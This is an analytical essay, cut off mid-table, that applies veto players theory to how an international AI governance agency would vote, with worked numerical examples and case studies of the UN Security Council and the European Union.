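# Veto Players and an International AI Agency: Participation Against Policy Paralysis

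## What veto players theory says about deadlock and participation

Veto players theory is a political science theory about how hard it is to change a policy. George Tsebelis of the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced it in the 1990s to compare very different kinds of national governments, and he later applied it to the European Union. He uses the term "veto players" for the actors who must agree to a change. The theory's central claim is that a policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their wishes lie further apart.

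Veto players theory applies to the design of an international AI agency through which governments would set common rules for advanced AI systems and revise them as the technology changes. Joining would be voluntary, and a government that expects to be outvoted on security or industrial policy may join only if it can block decisions. An agency without the United States and China would leave out the two states that lead the field. But every state that can block decisions must also agree to each revision of the rules. Giving states a veto to bring them in therefore makes the agency slower, and its rules may go out of date faster than its members can agree on new ones.

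### Terms

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change a policy. A federal law in the United States, for example, normally needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best. The ideal points lie on a line when one issue is at stake, and in a space with one dimension per issue when there are several. Tsebelis assumes that an actor prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its ideal point. The policy now in force is the status quo, and its winset is the set of policies that could replace it under the voting rule. If every veto player must agree, the winset contains only the policies that all of them prefer to the status quo.

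For some policies the winset is empty, because any move away from them makes at least one veto player worse off. These policies form the unanimity core, which Tsebelis in his later work also calls the Pareto set. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, the difficulty of moving far from the status quo. People who dislike the result usually call this stability gridlock. A small winset offers few alternatives, so any change is small. If negotiating takes much time and effort, the actors may not pursue a small gain, and the old policy stays.

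The agenda setter chooses which proposal the others vote on, and it picks the one it likes best among those they would accept. The default is the rule that applies if the actors reach no agreement. In most legislatures the default is the status quo. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, cites the political scientist Herbert Döring's data on 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991, where parliaments held a final vote against the status quo 73 percent of the time. An international agreement can have a different default, such as expiry on a fixed date, and Tsebelis concedes that "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact than "winset of the status quo".

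### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis explains policy stability by three properties of the veto players. On number, he argues that adding a veto player never makes policy easier to change. Any change that all four players accept is also acceptable to any three of them, so the winset of the four lies inside the winset of the three. On distance, he argues that if one veto player stays put and another moves further away from it along the same line, the winset shrinks or stays the same size.

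The claim about internal cohesion concerns collective actors, such as a parliament or a council that votes by majority. Such a body has no single ideal point, because different majorities within it may want different things. Tsebelis replaces the ideal point with a small central region called the yolk. On two issues, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with a majority of members on or to one side and a majority on or to the other. If the yolk has radius r and its center is at distance d from the status quo, every policy that a majority could prefer to the status quo lies within d + 2r of that center. A single person has a yolk of radius zero. A divided body has a larger yolk and accepts a wider range of proposals, which makes policy easier to change, because a proposer who fails with one majority can try another.

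That result holds for simple majorities. Many international bodies instead require a qualified majority, which is more than half the votes but less than all of them, and there division has the opposite effect. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis shows that the winset shrinks as the required share rises, that it can become empty, and that it is larger when members' positions are close together. The paper also describes two ways an ordinary majority rule can become stricter without any change in its text. In an assembly of six equal parties, four votes make a majority, so if one party always votes no, the proposer needs four of the remaining five. Absences have the same effect when the rule requires a majority of all members. If a quarter of the members are absent, a proposal needs two thirds of those present; if a third are absent, it needs three quarters; and if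 half are absent, it needs all of them. An agency can therefore come close to requiring unanimity even if its charter gives no member a veto.

Tsebelis qualifies all three claims by noting that many veto players with distant ideal points are sufficient but not necessary for policy stability. A government with one veto player can change a policy at will but may leave it alone for decades. The theory identifies when large change is impossible, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a possible change will happen.

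Tsebelis also does not treat stability as a fault. People who dislike the status quo will want institutions that can change it quickly, and those who like it will want institutions that make change difficult. Michael Munger, who reviewed the 2002 book for the Independent Institute, goes further and defends stability. He recalls the *liberum veto* of seventeenth-century Poland, which allowed a noble to end a session of the parliament and void everything it had done. Munger writes that most people blame this rule for a weak government and the country's downfall, but he doubts that a weak government is the worst thing that can happen to a country. Whether stability would be good for an AI agency depends on how good its first rules are and how long they stay good. A rule that works well when governments adopt it can become unsuitable as the technology changes, and Tsebelis counts an outside shock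 to a desirable process among the situations that call for decisiveness.

### A worked example on one issue

Suppose governments must agree on how strict a common rule on AI development should be, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). State A's ideal point is 3 and state B's is 6. Both hold a veto, and the status quo is 1. A's ideal point is two points from the status quo, so A accepts anything from 1 to 5. B's is five points away, so B accepts anything from 1 to 10. The winset, the set of policies both accept, runs from 1 to 5.

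A third state with a veto and an ideal point at 5 would accept everything between 1 and 9. That range includes the whole winset of A and B, so the third veto changes nothing. If the third state's ideal point were at 2 instead, it would accept only what lies between 1 and 3, and the winset would shrink to that range. Both cases have three veto players, so a count of vetoes alone can mislead.

If the status quo is at 4, A will agree only to a laxer rule and B only to a stricter one, so no change can pass. The same holds for every status quo from 3 to 6, the unanimity core of the two states.

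The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. With the status quo at 1, A can propose its own ideal point, 3, and B will accept. If B proposes instead, it can get a point just under 5, the furthest A will accept. The table gives the outcomes, ignoring the small margin at the edges.

| Veto players at | Policy if talks fail | Winset | Result if the laxest state proposes | Result if the strictest state proposes |
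|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 | empty | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 6 | 0 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 6 |

The right to propose is worth two points on the scale when A and B are alone, one point when the state at 2 also holds a veto, and nothing when the winset is empty. This illustrates Tsebelis's general result that agenda setting matters less as policy stability rises. He traces the difference between proposing and vetoing to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote of tribunes with "only the right of protesting by their veto." In practice, the right to propose often comes with conditions, as in the European Parliament, and its value depends on them.

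The last row of the table shows the effect of a different default. The rule again stands at 4, but it lapses on a fixed date unless the members renew it, leaving no common rule. A and B therefore compare each proposal with 0 instead of 4. A accepts anything up to 6, and B accepts anything above 0. Their preferences and vetoes have not changed, but they can now agree on any new rule in that range. Expiry removes the deadlock, but it risks leaving the members with no common rule and raises the value of the right to propose to three points.

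The example can also represent policy drift, in which a rule's effect changes because the world changes while its text stays the same. Suppose the rule begins at 4 and better training methods weaken it each year. As its effective strictness falls from 4 to 3, it moves closer to A's ideal point, so A blocks every correction. A wants a tighter rule only once the effect falls below 3. When it reaches 2, the two states can agree on anything up to 4, and B may then recover what it lost. Drift can also make a rule stricter, as when a fixed limit catches more and more ordinary systems. In that case, B will not agree to relax the rule until its effective strictness exceeds 6. Two veto players therefore leave drift uncorrected across the whole distance between their ideal points, so the farther apart those points are, the more out of date a technical rule can get.

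### Absorption

The veto held by the state at 5 in the example never made a difference, because the existing veto players already blocked everything that state would block. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The result holds for any number of issues, provided that preferences depend only on distance.

Let s be the status quo and x a proposal. For an actor with ideal point c, define

g(c) = |c − s|² − |c − x|².

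The actor prefers x to s exactly when g(c) is positive, that is, when x is the nearer of the two. Multiplying out the squares removes the term |c|², which leaves

g(c) = 2c·(x − s) + |s|² − |x|².

This expression is linear in c apart from a constant, so along a straight line it changes at a constant rate. Now take two veto players, at A and B, who both prefer x. Any point C on the line between them has the form C = tA + (1 − t)B, with t between 0 and 1, and therefore

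g(C) = t·g(A) + (1 − t)·g(B).

Both terms on the right are positive or zero and at least one is positive, so g(C) is positive. The actor at C therefore also prefers x and would never veto a change that A and B both want. Tsebelis proves the same thing geometrically by drawing the plane that bisects the segment from s to x at a right angle. The ideal points of all actors who prefer x lie on one side of this plane. An actor who rejected x would have to be on the other side, outside the region that the supporters enclose. His proof covers any number of veto players, who together absorb every actor whose ideal point lies in the region between them.

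He illustrates this with French politics. A president who belongs to the parliamentary majority can veto a government ordinance by refusing to sign it, but this power has no effect because he wants much the same things as the majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his signature.

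Absorption helps an agency with two veto holders less than the one-issue example suggests. On a single scale, two veto holders at the extremes absorb every state between them, so giving any of those states a veto makes policy no harder to change. With two or more issues, the core of two veto holders is still only the line segment between their ideal points. A segment has no area, so a third state's ideal point will fall exactly on it only by coincidence.

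A third state can also block a change that two others want even if its position lies between theirs on every issue taken separately. Suppose two scales from 0 to 10 measure limits on computing power and the intrusiveness of inspections. State A wants 2 on both scales, state B wants 8 on both, and state C wants 7 on computing limits and 3 on inspections. The status quo is 6 on computing limits and 2 on inspections, and someone proposes 4 on both. A's distance from the policy would fall from 4 to about 2.8, and B's would fall from about 6.3 to 5.7. C's would rise from about 1.4 to 3.2, so C vetoes the change.

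How much C blocks depends on how far it is from the line between A and B, and a state very near the line blocks little. Absorption also depends on the number of existing vetoes. On two issues, three veto players who are not on one line form a triangle that can absorb a fourth. With three issues, it takes four players to enclose any volume. Absorption is therefore least likely when an agency starts with two vetoes, unless the two holders disagree along the same line as everyone else. Drafters of an AI agreement who are considering a third veto need to know whether the two existing holders disagree along that line.

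### Why states ask for vetoes

So far, each additional veto has appeared to be a drawback or, at best, harmless. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the opposing argument before Tsebelis developed his theory, in a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that Econlib hosts online as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They ask how many members of a group a rational person would want to agree before the group may act, and they weigh two costs.

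External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against his interests. They are highest when any single member can commit the whole group, fall as more members must agree, and reach zero at unanimity, since nobody consents to his own loss. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, steeply so near unanimity. When agreement need not be unanimous, a member who demands exorbitant terms can be replaced by another, but unanimity gives each member a monopoly on his own consent, and the most stubborn negotiator gets the most. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that never happen, and they suggest that the costs might approach infinity in groups of substantial size.

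The best rule for a given person is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. If decision costs were negligible, that rule would always be unanimity, as the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes. The best rule also varies with the subject. Where collective action could severely harm a person, for example by changing property rights, he may accept long delays in return for protection. He may even prefer no collective action to action under a lower threshold.

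That last step is the participation constraint, the condition that a state must expect to do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it. On the scale of strictness, state A's ideal is 3 and a world without an agency is at 1, two points away. The agency would open with a rule at 4, only one point from A's ideal, so A gains by joining if that rule lasts. But A fears that a majority of members will later tighten the rule to 7, four points away. If A's losses grow in proportion to distance and it puts the chance of such a vote at p, its expected distance inside the agency is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 4, or 1 + 3p, compared with 2 outside. A therefore joins without a veto only if p is one third or less. A veto would let it block the tighter rule, so it would then join whatever the value of p.

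In the same example, others may have reason to grant A the veto. B, at 6, is five points from the outcome without an agency and two points from a rule at 4. B would prefer that A join without a veto, but if A refuses those terms, B is still better off with an agency that never changes its rule than with no agency. If drift reduces the rule's effect to 3 and A still blocks a correction, B is three points away, which is still closer than five. In this example, then, deadlock inside the agency is better for B than A's absence. The ranking can reverse if the frozen rule itself does harm, for instance by leading governments to rely on a limit that no longer works.

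Buchanan and Tullock assume that nobody knows in advance who will be in the deciding group, so each member weighs both the external costs of being outvoted and the costs of reaching a decision. That assumption would not hold in an agency that gave vetoes to the United States and China. Those two states would face no external costs from the agency's votes, while every other member would still risk losing a vote and would share in the delay. A third state has its own participation constraint, and it may ask for a veto too, or for some other protection.

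Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, rather than to the great powers. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarizes their argument as a balance between decision costs and "exploitation costs," the losses of outvoted states. Posner and Sykes predict that groups of similar states will choose rules further from unanimity, because members that want the same things have less to fear from a vote. Vetoes are therefore most likely where members' preferences differ most, which is also where Tsebelis expects them to do the most to prevent change.

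The figures in the Forethought overview loosely fit this. Of the intergovernmental organizations in the decades after the Second World War, about 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Small organizations and security organizations used unanimity more often. The overview is a self-described rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, so its percentages are only approximate. Many organizations also use different rules for different kinds of decision.

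States have a further reason to choose unanimity, because no outside authority can make a sovereign state obey a vote it has lost. In Maggi and Morelli's model, in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, a voting rule works only if the losers find it worthwhile to comply, and this makes unanimity the best rule over a wide range of conditions. Under those conditions, a majority rule lets the agency adopt decisions quickly, but outvoted states can then ignore them.

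A right to leave can satisfy the participation constraint without a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join organizations when they are free to leave, because this insures them against later policy changes. In their data on organizations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than by unanimity. In the example, a right to leave would limit A's loss to two points, since A could always return to the world at 1. But if A left, the other members would lose the state whose membership they wanted, so a right to leave is a weaker substitute for a veto when the agency depends on one or two particular states.

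Weighted voting is another substitute, and Forethought describes two cases. The United States could have built a satellite communications system by itself, but for the sake of its public image it worked through an international organization, Intelsat, and gave up some control. Under the interim agreements, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After sixty days the additional share fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could obtain without Europe, so the European states could delay a decision but not stop it. The other case is the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor. According to the overview, its members would not accept weighted voting in 1994, so the United States stayed out.

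### Objections

The most thorough criticism of the theory is Steffen Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), which accepts that actors use vetoes to protect their interests but doubts that researchers can establish what those interests are. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from behavior, often the same behavior they want to explain. If they are flexible enough in choosing ideal points, they can fit a veto player explanation to almost any outcome.

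Ganghof separates the outcomes actors want from what they want a law to contain. Only their preferences about the law enter a winset, and these depend on their beliefs about which policies bring about which results. His example is the American tax reform of 1986, after which other rich countries cut their rates. A study by Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found smaller cuts in countries with more than one veto player, and Tsebelis took this as support. But the left-wing governments of Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, which they did not favor in principle. Ganghof infers that the American reform changed what finance ministers believed about taxes. If it changed beliefs across countries, it probably also changed them among the veto players within each country, and the number of veto players should then have made little difference.

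Ganghof is equally skeptical of Tsebelis's own test, on labor laws in Western Europe. The most ideologically diverse governments passed about one law fewer than single-party governments, but the result loses statistical significance without four unusual governments, three of which had been in office for a very long time. Tsebelis measured preferences on a general left-right scale that did not vary over time, and Ganghof suspects that researchers would have blamed the scale rather than the theory if the result had been negative. He concludes that the theory may serve better as a coherent framework than as a testable claim.

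Parts of the theory survive this criticism because they need little or no measurement. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, whatever the players want, because the winset is the overlap of the sets of changes each player would accept. On a single issue, an observer can tell whether the status quo is stuck by knowing which veto players want the laxest and the strictest rule and whether the present rule lies between them. Exact distances matter for finer predictions, such as how large a change will be. For these, Ganghof reasonably demands evidence about preferences from somewhere other than the vote. For governments, that evidence can come from proposals and position papers that predate a negotiation.

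His point about beliefs is harder to answer, and it applies fairly well to AI. Two governments may both want to avoid a catastrophe but prefer different rules because they disagree about how likely one is. A serious incident or a convincing experiment could move their ideal points closer together even if their goals stayed the same. A deadlock predicted from governments' current positions might therefore end within weeks, and a predicted agreement might not last.

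Ganghof's other objection is that some veto players block proposals that would benefit them, while others accept proposals that would not. He expresses this as a sacrifice ratio, which is the farthest a new policy can be from an actor's ideal point and still be accepted, divided by the distance from that ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis's players have a ratio of exactly one because they accept any improvement on the status quo. An opposition party that doesn't want to make the government look effective may have a ratio well below one, and a small coalition partner that wants to stay in office may have a ratio above one.

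B's ideal policy is 6 on the strictness scale, five points from the status quo at 1. With a ratio of 0.5, B accepts only policies within 2.5 points of its ideal, so it rejects anything below 3.5. When A writes the proposal, it can no longer get 3 and must offer 3.5. If A instead has a ratio of 1.5, perhaps because its leaders want credit for a treaty, it accepts a rule as strict as 6, and B gets its ideal policy when it proposes. A ratio below one seems likely between rival states whenever one government regards the other's success as its own loss.

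These ratios change the size of each player's acceptable set but not the method, since the winset is still the overlap of those sets. They do weaken any conclusion that depends on counting all vetoes as equal. Ganghof's example is the Australian Senate, where small parties held the deciding votes for decades. Their formal veto was as strong as any, but they had no chance of forming a government, so they gained little from obstruction and tended to be accommodating.

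A record with few vetoes does not count against veto players theory. An agenda setter who knows what the other veto players will refuse does not propose it, so a count of vetoes cast understates the effect of veto power.

Tsebelis's most explicit assumption is that veto players do not trade their consent for other benefits. Munger objects in his Independent Institute review that a veto is a property right, like a homeowner's right to refuse to sell. The holder can trade it for political tribute or for support on another matter, so a state whose ideal point is far from a proposal may still vote for it. Munger adds that economists had worked out most of this before Tsebelis, naming Buchanan and Tullock, as well as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, whose 1970s model of agenda control depended on the "reversion point," the equivalent of the default.

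Tsebelis grants that such payments happen. He excludes them because almost any outcome becomes possible once an actor can accept a loss today for a favor tomorrow, which leaves no room for systematic analysis. Ganghof agrees that the theory depends on this exclusion, since even many veto players could easily reach agreement if they cared about different issues. A winset is therefore best understood as the range of agreements states can reach on the issues in front of them without compensation. Payments, favors and package deals, which repay a loss on one issue with a gain on another, can extend that range.

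Even with compensation, however, additional veto players make agreement harder to reach. Buchanan and Tullock's argument about stubbornness applies to every veto holder who would consent in return for compensation. Each can demand the whole gain from the agreement, and each has reason to hold out longer than the others. The more such holders there are, the more compensation the proposer has to offer and the longer the bargaining takes. A state that accepts compensation for consenting to one rule also keeps its veto over the next, so an agency that had to revise its rules every year or two would have to compensate states again at each revision.

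## The UN Security Council: the same five vetoes before and after the Cold War

The UN Security Council is responsible for international peace and security, and it can impose sanctions and authorize military force. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto any non-procedural decision. The number of vetoes has stayed at five since 1945, while relations among the five states have moved from hostility to cooperation and then much of the way back toward hostility. The Council is therefore a natural test of Tsebelis's claim that the distance between veto players matters as well as their number.

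### Why five states have vetoes

*Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent monitoring group Security Council Report, traces the veto to two problems with the League of Nations, which the UN replaced. Any member of the League's council could block action, and the UN's founders blamed this rule for the League's gridlock. The United States never joined the League, and the founders wanted the great powers to have a stake in the new body. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to reserve the veto for the permanent members.

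Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference that year, some arguing that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states and that a fixed list of permanent members would not keep up with changes in world power. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation replied that they could defeat the veto, but that they would be tearing up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy of the draft. The sponsoring governments, which were to be permanent members themselves, defended the veto by stating the participation constraint. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to take on duties as serious as keeping the peace because of a decision "in which they had not concurred".

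It is less clear that the veto was necessary. Connally was negotiating, and nobody tested whether the great powers would have settled for less. A veto is also not always enough to secure participation, since the United States could have had one in the League's council and still stayed out. The veto has also been nearly impossible to withdraw. Amending the Charter takes a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto.

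### Resolutions and vetoes since 1946

The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, so its pace is easy to calculate. It reached number 232 in December 1966, after 21 years, and number 418 in November 1977. The last resolution of 1989 was number 646 and the last of 1999 was number 1284, so the Council adopted almost as many resolutions in the 1990s as in the previous 44 years. The table adds recent figures from Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) and veto counts from the same group's study of the veto.

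| Period | Resolutions per year | Vetoed texts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 15 | about 4.4 |
| 1990–1999 | 64 | 1 |
| 2014–2023 | 59 | 3.7 (2015–2024) |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 |

The annual number of resolutions fell from 57 in 2021 to 54, 50, 46 and then 44 in 2025, the lowest since 1991. The fall continued in 2026. Resolution 2807 dates from 12 December 2025, and Mereja's *UN Security Council renews al-Shabaab sanctions on Somalia* reports that the Council adopted resolution 2839 on 30 November 2026. The Council therefore adopted at most 32 resolutions in the first eleven months of 2026.

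The Council's output of resolutions rose more than fourfold after the Cold War and has since fallen by about a third. The number of vetoes stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain these changes, but their timing fits a change in the distance between the permanent members' preferences. Unanimous support also became less common during the recent decline, falling from 84 percent of the resolutions adopted from 2014 to 2023 to 61 percent of those adopted in 2025.

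These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they use votes to measure the distance between members, and that distance is supposed to explain the votes. Ganghof's objection applies in full. Demand for action also changed in the 1990s, when the Council took on many civil wars that it would earlier have left alone, and more work produces more resolutions whatever the members' preferences. But Security Council Report counts more conflicts today than at any time since the Second World War, so a Council that merely responded to need would be adopting more resolutions, and the number has recently declined.

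The content of resolutions and vetoes also changed. During the Cold War the Council authorized only two sanctions regimes, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. It now oversees many sanctions regimes and peace operations with fixed end dates, and each renewal counts as a resolution even if it changes nothing. In 2025 the United States pushed for shorter extensions of missions in Haiti and Yemen, which raised the number of resolutions needed to keep them going. Of the 96 vetoes the Soviet Union cast during the Cold War, 37 blocked applications for UN membership, a dispute that has little to do with today's deadlocks.

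Tsebelis's theory is about how far policy can move, which a count of resolutions does not measure. The Council's only resolution on Ukraine in 2025 was a short text that asked for a swift end to the war and did not mention Ukraine's territorial integrity. A unanimous vote can also conceal disagreement. All fifteen members voted for the Somalia resolution of November 2026, but Mereja reports that the United States called some members' efforts to weaken sanctions "shameful", while Russia questioned whether the ship inspections it had just voted to renew did any good. A count of vetoes also leaves out the drafts that nobody submitted. In a General Assembly debate reported by the United Nations, Myanmar's delegate complained that "de facto vetoes" had paralyzed the Council's work on his country.

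A comparison within the same years avoids some of these problems. Besides resolutions, the Council issues presidential statements, which are formal but weaker, and press statements, which are informal. Both need the agreement of all fifteen members, so they have fifteen veto players, while a resolution has five. The Council adopted about a quarter fewer resolutions in 2025 than its annual average for the decade to 2023. Presidential statements fell from an average of 22 a year in 2011–2020 to 8 in 2025, and press statements from 88 a year in 2013–2022 to 34, both drops of more than 60 percent. The theory predicts this larger fall in statements if members' preferences moved apart under both rules at once, although members may also care less about statements than they did.

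Part of the gap comes from abstention. In Council practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, so it can let a text it dislikes pass without endorsing it. China and Russia did this in 2025 on the American-drafted resolutions on Gaza and Haiti, neither of which could have passed as a presidential statement.

### The 1965 enlargement and absorption

The Council began with eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added four elected seats, for a total of fifteen, and raised the requirement to nine votes. It added no individual vetoes, but the elected members can block a resolution collectively. If all five permanent members favor a text, it still needs four more votes, so seven of the ten elected members can stop it by voting no or abstaining. Before the enlargement, it took five of six. When permanent members abstain,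 fewer elected members are needed to block a text. The resolution on Gaza received thirteen votes and would have failed if five of its supporters had voted no or abstained.

This collective veto makes policy harder to change only if the permanent members' vetoes do not absorb it. If all five permanent members prefer a text to the status quo, so does every elected member whose ideal point lies in the region between theirs. Blocking the text therefore requires seven elected members who are outside that region and prefer the status quo. Elected members who want more action than any permanent member are also outside the region, but they have no reason to reject a smaller step in their direction.

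The Gaza drafts that all ten elected members wrote together in June and September 2025 are an example of this last situation. Both received fourteen votes, and the United States vetoed both. The elected members had more than enough votes, but the outcome depended on one permanent member that was closer to the status quo than they were. In March 2024, however, the Council adopted the elected members' draft demanding a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan. Drafting a text helps the elected members only when every permanent member is willing at least to abstain.

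The enlargement does not appear to have slowed the Council, which adopted about 11 resolutions a year up to December 1966 and about 17 a year over the next eleven years. Decolonization was also bringing new disputes before the Council, so the increase does not show that a larger Council works faster, though it does suggest that adding four seats without vetoes was at most a small obstacle.

The collective veto is not always redundant. In 2018, permanent members vetoed three draft resolutions, and four others failed because they had too few votes, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*. Some of those four might have been vetoed if they had reached nine votes, in which case the shortage of votes did not affect the outcome.

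Absorption also applies among the permanent members. Security Council Report finds that China has cast 15 vetoes since 2007, all of them alongside Russia, and that China often abstains when Russia vetoes alone. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since around the end of the Cold War. On this record, almost every text that failed by veto in recent years would still have failed if only Russia and the United States had held vetoes. The other three vetoes may still matter in negotiations, where a state can threaten one without casting it, and China might veto more often if it could not rely on Russia. But drafters probably have to satisfy fewer than five separate positions.

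### Acting outside the Council

A veto leaves the Council's policy unchanged, but it does not stop a powerful state from acting on its own. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) uses game theory to study bargaining between one superpower and other states that hold vetoes and have conflicting interests. He finds that the superpower's ability to act alone or with an ally lets it reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though these usually fall short of the policy it most prefers.

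An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how forcefully the world responds to a crisis, and the status quo is 2. The superpower's ideal point is 9 and a reluctant veto holder's is 1. Since the status quo lies between them, no change can pass. Now suppose the superpower could bring the response to 8 by acting alone, but the expense and loss of legitimacy would be as bad for it as three points of distance from its ideal point. Acting alone would then leave it four points worse off than its ideal, compared with seven under the status quo, so its threat to act alone is credible.

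Without an agreement, the reluctant state now faces an outcome of 8, so it prefers any agreement below that. The superpower prefers any agreement above 5 to acting alone. The two can therefore settle anywhere between 5 and 8, near 8 if the superpower writes the proposal and near 5 if the other state does. If acting alone reduced the superpower's payoff by seven points instead of three, its threat would not be credible and the deadlock would return.

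The danger is that the reluctant state misjudges that cost. If it believes the superpower is bluffing, it vetoes every proposal and the superpower acts alone, although both would have preferred an agreement at 6. Voeten shows that uncertainty about whether a threat is credible can produce unilateral action that every party would rather have avoided.

In this model, the busy 1990s have a second explanation. After the Soviet collapse the United States could act alone with much less risk, so other veto holders may have accepted its texts without wanting the same things. *Living with the Veto* reports that many states embraced or accepted American predominance in that decade and others were too weak to challenge it, which fits either explanation. A wider winset may therefore reflect a worse alternative to agreement or closer preferences, and resolution counts cannot show which. The abstentions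 by China and Russia on Gaza and Haiti in 2025 are similarly hard to interpret. Both had serious misgivings about the texts and may have expected the United States to go ahead regardless, but countries in each region supported the resolutions, which would also have discouraged a veto.

A state can gain a similar advantage by minding less than others if an arrangement ends. The Council's missions expire unless it renews them, so the United States could secure cuts in 2025 by being the member most willing to let them lapse. At American request, the Council dropped two tasks from its mission in Colombia. The 2015 resolution on Iran had a different default, a mechanism for restoring suspended UN sanctions.

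Voeten's model shows that a veto protects its holder less when a rival can act outside the institution. The model takes the vetoes as given, so it does not show that a great power needs one before it will join. In the example, the reluctant state's veto fully protects it only as long as the superpower has no alternative. Once the superpower has one, the veto wins concessions instead. Those concessions can still justify joining, because without a forum the result would be 8. The superpower can use the forum to avoid the burden of acting alone. If two rivals could each proceed without an AI agency, both would be in the superpower's position on some issues, and giving each a veto would not restrain either outside the agency.

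### Votes that nobody can enforce

Maggi and Morelli use a simple model in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006) to argue for unanimity where nobody can enforce a vote. A group of states repeatedly decides whether to act together, and an action benefits them only if all take part. Each state learns privately whether it would gain or lose overall from the action. An outvoted state can refuse to comply, but the others then stop cooperating permanently.

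Suppose there are three states, the benefit to each is 1, and the cost to each is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. If two votes are enough, the average gain per state is 0.125 for each decision. Under unanimity it is half that, because the group passes up actions that would be worthwhile overall. But under majority rule an outvoted state loses 0.5 by complying. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next decision relative to the present one. It complies only if

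0.5 ≤ 0.125 × δ / (1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 0.8. Below that, majority decisions collapse and unanimity is the best rule the group can sustain. Raising the threshold part of the way does not help, since the outvoted state's temptation to refuse is the same whether it lost by one vote or by ten.

The weight δ is higher when governments are stable and when the organization makes decisions often. Like-minded states can sustain majority rule with a lower δ. If the three states' costs almost always coincide, the gain per decision approaches 0.25 and the required δ falls toward two thirds. In the model, similar states favor majority rule even though they would seldom block each other under unanimity, because cooperation is worth more to them and they have more to lose by defecting. Higher stakes make majority rule harder to sustain. For a middle range of δ, the best arrangement is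 unanimity on sensitive issues and majority voting on technical ones. Payments to the losing side also allow majority voting to hold under a wider range of conditions.

In this account, vetoes serve more to secure compliance than to persuade states to join. States accept majority voting from the start if they expect outvoted members to carry out decisions, and insist on unanimity if they do not. An agency could therefore decide technical updates by majority even if its most sensitive decisions required unanimity.

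The model assumes that all states start out alike, but the Security Council's members plainly differ. In their closing remarks, the economists suggest that states with less to lose from a breakdown would be harder to punish, and that for middle values of δ the best rule would probably give vetoes to them alone. This resembles the Council's arrangement, though the economists offer the prediction as an intuition, without proof.

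They also suggest that a group could expel a state that defects, and that this would hurt the other members only slightly if the organization is already at its best size. That reasoning fails when the organization depends on the defector. An AI agency could threaten to expel a minor member, but expelling the United States or China would defeat much of the agency's purpose.

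## The European Union: whether enlargement slowed legislation

In the Security Council, the number of vetoes stayed the same while the distance between the permanent members' preferences changed, but in the European Union both have changed. Six states founded it in the 1950s, enlargements brought it to 28 members by 2013, and it has had 27 since the United Kingdom left in 2020. Veto players theory predicts slower decisions when new members' preferences are far from those of the old members, especially where every government must agree. Studies of thousands of EU laws disagree on whether enlargement slowed decisions, but most find that the voting rule has a large effect on speed.

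### Who can block a law under a qualified majority

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has almost the sole right to propose laws. Ministers from the member governments vote on them in the Council, and the directly elected European Parliament has had the power to propose amendments to many of them since 1987. The treaties require unanimity in the Council on some subjects and a qualified majority on others. In the EU of fifteen members, large states had more votes than small ones, and a qualified majority was 62 votes out of 87. Since 2014 it has generally been 55 percent of the states, now 15 of 27, containing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large ones can't stop a law by themselves.

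Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, illustrate the effect of the voting rule with seven governments whose ideal points are the whole numbers from 1 to 7. Under unanimity, the governments at 1 and 7 are pivotal, meaning that a change can't pass without them, and no status quo between 1 and 7 can move. If five votes are enough, a proposal to move policy upward can pass without the governments at 1 and 2, so the government at 3 becomes pivotal. For a downward move, the government at 5 is pivotal. Only a status quo between 3 and 5 is then stuck.

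The table extends the example to nine governments, with seven votes needed for a qualified majority.

| Governments' ideal points | Stuck under unanimity | Stuck under qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
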